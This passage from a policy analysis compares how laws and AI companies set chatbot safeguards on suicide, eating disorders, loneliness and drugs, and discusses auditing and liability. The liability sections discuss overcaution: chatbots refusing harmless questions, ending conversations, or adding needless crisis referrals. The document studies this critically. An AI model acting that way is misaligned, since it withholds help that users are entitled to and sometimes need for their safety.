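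If the system is unsure of the domain too often, a calibrated policy becomes a uniformly strict one in practice. It also isn't always clear which rule is stricter. Someone who asks about the signs of an overdose may have taken drugs for pleasure or tried to kill themselves. Withholding the signs would be more restrictive but less safe in both cases. The company should therefore choose the response that would do the least harm if the system has misjudged the domain, which may mean giving more information.

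### A shared minimum for overlapping domains

A company could also give every overlapping domain the same basic protections and vary only the rest. In any conversation about low mood, loneliness, food or drugs, the chatbot would respond to signs of suicide risk, withhold details that make suicide or self-harm easier, and explain when to seek emergency help. It would then ask the man who drinks every night whether he is thinking about suicide, even if the system had labelled his conversation "alcohol".

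A shared minimum makes a wrong label less harmful, but it also removes some of the benefit of a right one. If it reduced L from 40 to 10 and G from 10 to 8, calibration would be better than a single rule as long as the system mislabelled fewer than 44% of conversations, up from 20%. The system would keep the main advantage of a single rule, and the chatbot could still treat insomnia differently from a suicide plan.

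The minimum safeguards have to cover the ordinary subjects that systems confuse with dangerous ones, so the strict rule against writing severely restrictive diets should apply to conversations about fitness too.

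## What laws and company policies require, and whether they can be checked

Several governments have begun to regulate how chatbots handle these subjects. Most of these laws focus on suicide and self-harm, so they leave much the same gaps that Schoene and her colleagues found in the chatbots.

### Companion chatbot laws in four US states

In 2025 California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) lets a company offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with a similar referral (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*,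 2025).

The New York and California laws may not cover the same products. New York's law applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted and sustain a personal dialogue (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). It exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A general-purpose assistant might therefore fall outside the law even if many lonely people use it for company. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) says that California's definition is broader and may include such assistants.

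Oregon and Washington passed their own laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The table lists the subjects named in each state's safety rules.

| State | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Emotional dependence | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York | Yes | No | No | No |
| Oregon | Yes | No | Minors only | No |
| Washington | Yes | Yes | Minors only | No |

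Washington's law comes closest to uniform protection. The protocol it requires must include reasonable ways to identify self-harm, "including eating disorders", and to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Gluck points out that companies may struggle to tell harmful talk about eating from ordinary talk about health. The law also requires the same response to eating disorders as to other self-harm, which is a referral to "appropriate crisis resources" such as a suicide hotline. That could be a poor match for someone who needs a doctor to check their heart and doesn't think they are in crisis.

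Oregon's law takes some account of the person. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must have used clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. The law doesn't define that further intervention, so it leaves open how persistent a chatbot should be. Nepal and colleagues found that products differ widely on this.

Oregon and Washington both have rules to protect minors from emotional dependence on chatbots. Oregon requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington prohibits outputs designed to promote dependence or isolation from family and friends, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Because dependence builds up over months, a rule about what a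 chatbot is designed to do suits it better than a rule about single answers. However, enforcing a rule about design may require evidence of the company's intentions.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois adopted a blanket rule in 2025. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban applies equally to therapy for insomnia and for suicidal thoughts. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions.

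The act applies the same rule to every condition, but what counts as therapy isn't always clear. It defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A company that advertises an AI therapist plainly breaks the law. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose assistant does so when it helps someone examine an anxious thought, and a court would have to decide.

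The act also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this would stop a therapist from using a chatbot to screen clients for suicidal thoughts, although California and New York require companion chatbots to respond to such thoughts. The rule is a blanket one, but the state can vary the fine, up to $10,000 per violation, according to the harm done.

### The UK's tiers

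The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* comes closer to matching its rules to the stakes of each topic. It sorts content that is harmful to children into tiers. The highest tier includes content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, and services must prevent children of any age from encountering it. Content that encourages people to take physically harmful substances is in a lower tier, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act*. Services must protect only children in the age groups they judge to be at risk from that content.

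Parliament thus put eating disorders in the same tier as suicide, and drugs in a lower one. The tiers are also based on what content does, not its subject. An explanation of the signs of an overdose doesn't encourage anyone to take a drug, so the lower tier shouldn't cover it.

The law firm RPC reports in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) that the regulator, Ofcom, considers a chatbot covered by these rules only if it lets users share content with each other, works as a search service or publishes pornography. Many standalone chatbots do none of these. But if a user posts a chatbot's answer on social media, the company has to treat it like any other post, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*.

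The government has promised to close part of this gap by making all chatbot providers follow the act's duties on illegal content, DW reported. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers make regulations about illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The following month, Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* still described those changes as expected.

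An extension limited to illegal content would not cover all four domains equally. Computer Weekly reported that in December 2025 the government made encouraging serious self-harm a priority offence, alongside encouraging suicide. Selling illegal drugs is also a priority offence. But much of the advice that sustains eating disorders is legal, and the act deals with legal content that can be harmful through its tiers for children. A chatbot company could therefore be subject to the new duties and still have weaker obligations to protect a teenager with anorexia than a social media company has.

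### OpenAI's fixed rules and defaults

OpenAI publishes the most detailed company rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor developers can override the top-level rules, called "root" rules. Below these are rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, and defaults that developers or users can change.

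In the October 2025 version, these levels divide the four domains unevenly.

- **Suicide and self-harm:** a root rule forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm. It also applies when the context strongly suggests danger but the user hasn't mentioned any intention.
- **Loneliness:** another root rule forbids any relationship that undermines the user's ability or desire to have meaningful relationships with people.
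- **Eating disorders:** the Spec's example of someone who wants to starve in secret appears under a default that users and developers can explicitly override. The root rule on self-harm may cover starvation too, but its text doesn't mention eating.
- **Drugs:** a root rule against helping with illicit behaviour presumably covers illegal drugs, though the model may give neutral facts about consequences.

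In conversations about mental health, the model should "never change or quit the conversation", which rules out refusing to engage. A developer could override this rule, however, because it too is a default. Under the rule on illicit behaviour, the model should never decide whether to refuse by asking what a user intends. At least for illegal drugs, that excludes one use of the clarifying questions that many users and clinicians want.

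OpenAI's rules depend more on the user's age than on the topic, with nearly uniform protection for teenagers and more variation for adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists self-harm, dangerous substances, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret as areas that need extra care with under-18s. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* adds that the model should refuse to take part in substance misuse or in efforts to conceal harm. Under rules for teenagers in place since August 2026, ChatGPT should also not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

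The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but doesn't guarantee that they will. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior. Training can also fail to cover unusual situations or teach something that OpenAI didn't intend. The Spec leaves out some internal policies and other parts of the product, such as monitoring. Readers can't learn from it how likely a risk must be before a classifier acts.

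### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic specifies less in advance because its constitution relies mostly on the model's judgement. Its specific rules on disordered eating and drugs are in the system prompt for its consumer website, so they don't automatically apply when people use Claude through another company's product. The website is for adults only, so it has no teen version.

As of February 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect the user and stop the conversation when the risk of suicide or self-harm was high, the opposite of OpenAI's default. Both companies could comply with a law that requires only a protocol and a referral, even though the evidence on suicide favours staying in the conversation.

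### What an auditor could check

The UK's law sets different duties for different kinds of content, and Ofcom can fine companies that breach them. This is a counterexample to the argument, made by some supporters of a single rule, that outsiders can't enforce anything more complicated. Illinois's law is a single rule, but its most important term is still open to dispute.

A rule is easy to check when both its trigger and the required response are visible in the conversation. Anyone with a transcript can see whether a chatbot followed the rule "Give no calorie targets after a user discloses an eating disorder," though that rule applies in only one domain. "Respond appropriately to every vulnerable user" applies everywhere but is much harder to check.

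OpenAI has shown that a long document of varied rules can be tested. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of its Model Spec. Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as compliance. An AI model grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

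This test has fewer than three conversations per clause, which is too few to show whether a particular safeguard works. A model that broke a rule in 20% of cases would still pass all three conversations about half the time. Guo and Wolfe also caution that they did not weight the scores by importance, and that the conversations are simple and not designed to trick the model.

If a chatbot passes 300 out of 300 randomly chosen tests of one safeguard, an auditor can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on cases of that kind. Covering four domains would take 1,200 tests, and separate results for adults and teenagers would take 2,400. Auditors could feasibly run that many, since Mock and colleagues ran more than 32,000 simulated conversations.

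A uniform rule wouldn't much reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. A chatbot that failed 8% of tests on eating disorders and none in the other three domains would fail only 2% overall if the tests were evenly divided, so the auditor would have to test each domain separately under either kind of rule. A single rule would mainly save the work of deciding what a good answer looks like in each domain.

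### Missing data

Current reporting requirements are a poor basis for such an audit. California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made, but not how many people needed one. Two companies could each report 10,000 referrals even if one referred 9,000 of its 10,000 users at risk (a sensitivity of 90%) and the other referred only 2,000 of its 10,000 (20%).

An earlier version of the California bill would have required regular third-party audits and public summaries of the findings, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires neither. It does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law doesn't say which methods are suitable.

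More useful reports would give missed cases and false alarms for each domain and age group. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI for similar figures, including how often parental alerts fail, how long they take to arrive and how well the company identifies teenagers who are logged out or give a false age. Incident reports could reveal problems that tests miss, such as a harmful pattern that emerged over months. These reports would work best if companies also searched for such cases, since few users will report a danger they don't recognise.

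The argument that only simple rules can be enforced is strongest against a policy that adjusts answers to each user's estimated risk. If a system restricts an answer because it estimates a 20% chance of serious risk, the transcript won't include that estimate. An auditor would need the company's internal scores and evidence that about one in five users with that score were at risk, which is often unknown. Auditors could still send the same request with and without a stated age or disclosure and compare the answers, but this would test only the signs of risk they thought to include.

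State law can discourage companies from finding out whether their users are minors. California's extra duties towards minors apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor. Oregon's also apply if the company "has reason to believe" that the user is a minor, which makes it riskier to ignore signs of a user's age.

### Whether liability favours refusal

In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. None of these laws penalises a company just because its chatbot declined a harmless question. The lawsuits over the deaths of Adam Raine and Sam Nelson also concern what ChatGPT said rather than any information it withheld.

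The threshold formula shows how this could distort a company's choices. Suppose an unsafe answer does 19 times as much harm to users as a needless restriction, so the right threshold is 5%. If lawsuits make an unsafe answer cost the company 99 times as much as a needless restriction, it will prefer a threshold of 1% and restrict too many answers. Without any liability, an unsafe answer might cost it only four times as much, and it would then prefer a threshold of 20% and leave people in danger. Liability can therefore correct a company's lack of caution, but too much liability makes the company overcautious.

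One of the three goals in OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. But OpenAI also expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules to lose customers to competitors. The low refusal rates in HealthBench-Psych suggest that lawsuits have not yet led to widespread refusal, although that test counted only empty replies as refusals.

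Refusal can also be legally risky. A companion chatbot that ended the conversation when someone mentioned suicide would break New York's law if it gave no referral. In Oregon, even a referral may not be enough if the person keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. These laws give companies a stronger reason to add helpline numbers than to refuse, which may explain some of the unnecessary referrals that worry Common Sense Media.

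California's wording is more of a problem. From July 2027, companies must report their protocols to prohibit "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". A cautious lawyer could read this as barring the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts at all. The law's main requirement concerns preventing suicide and self-harm content, which a court could read more narrowly as content that encourages or assists suicide. Until the state clarifies this, a company that follows the clinical advice to ask directly about suicide may worry about the legal risk.

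Liability may also discourage companies from publishing exact thresholds, because a plaintiff could use any departure from them as evidence of negligence. A vague promise to "respond with care" is safer to publish but much less useful to an auditor. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting companies give regulators exact thresholds in confidence, and by counting a tested protocol in a company's favour only if the company also reports how often its chatbot refuses people needlessly.
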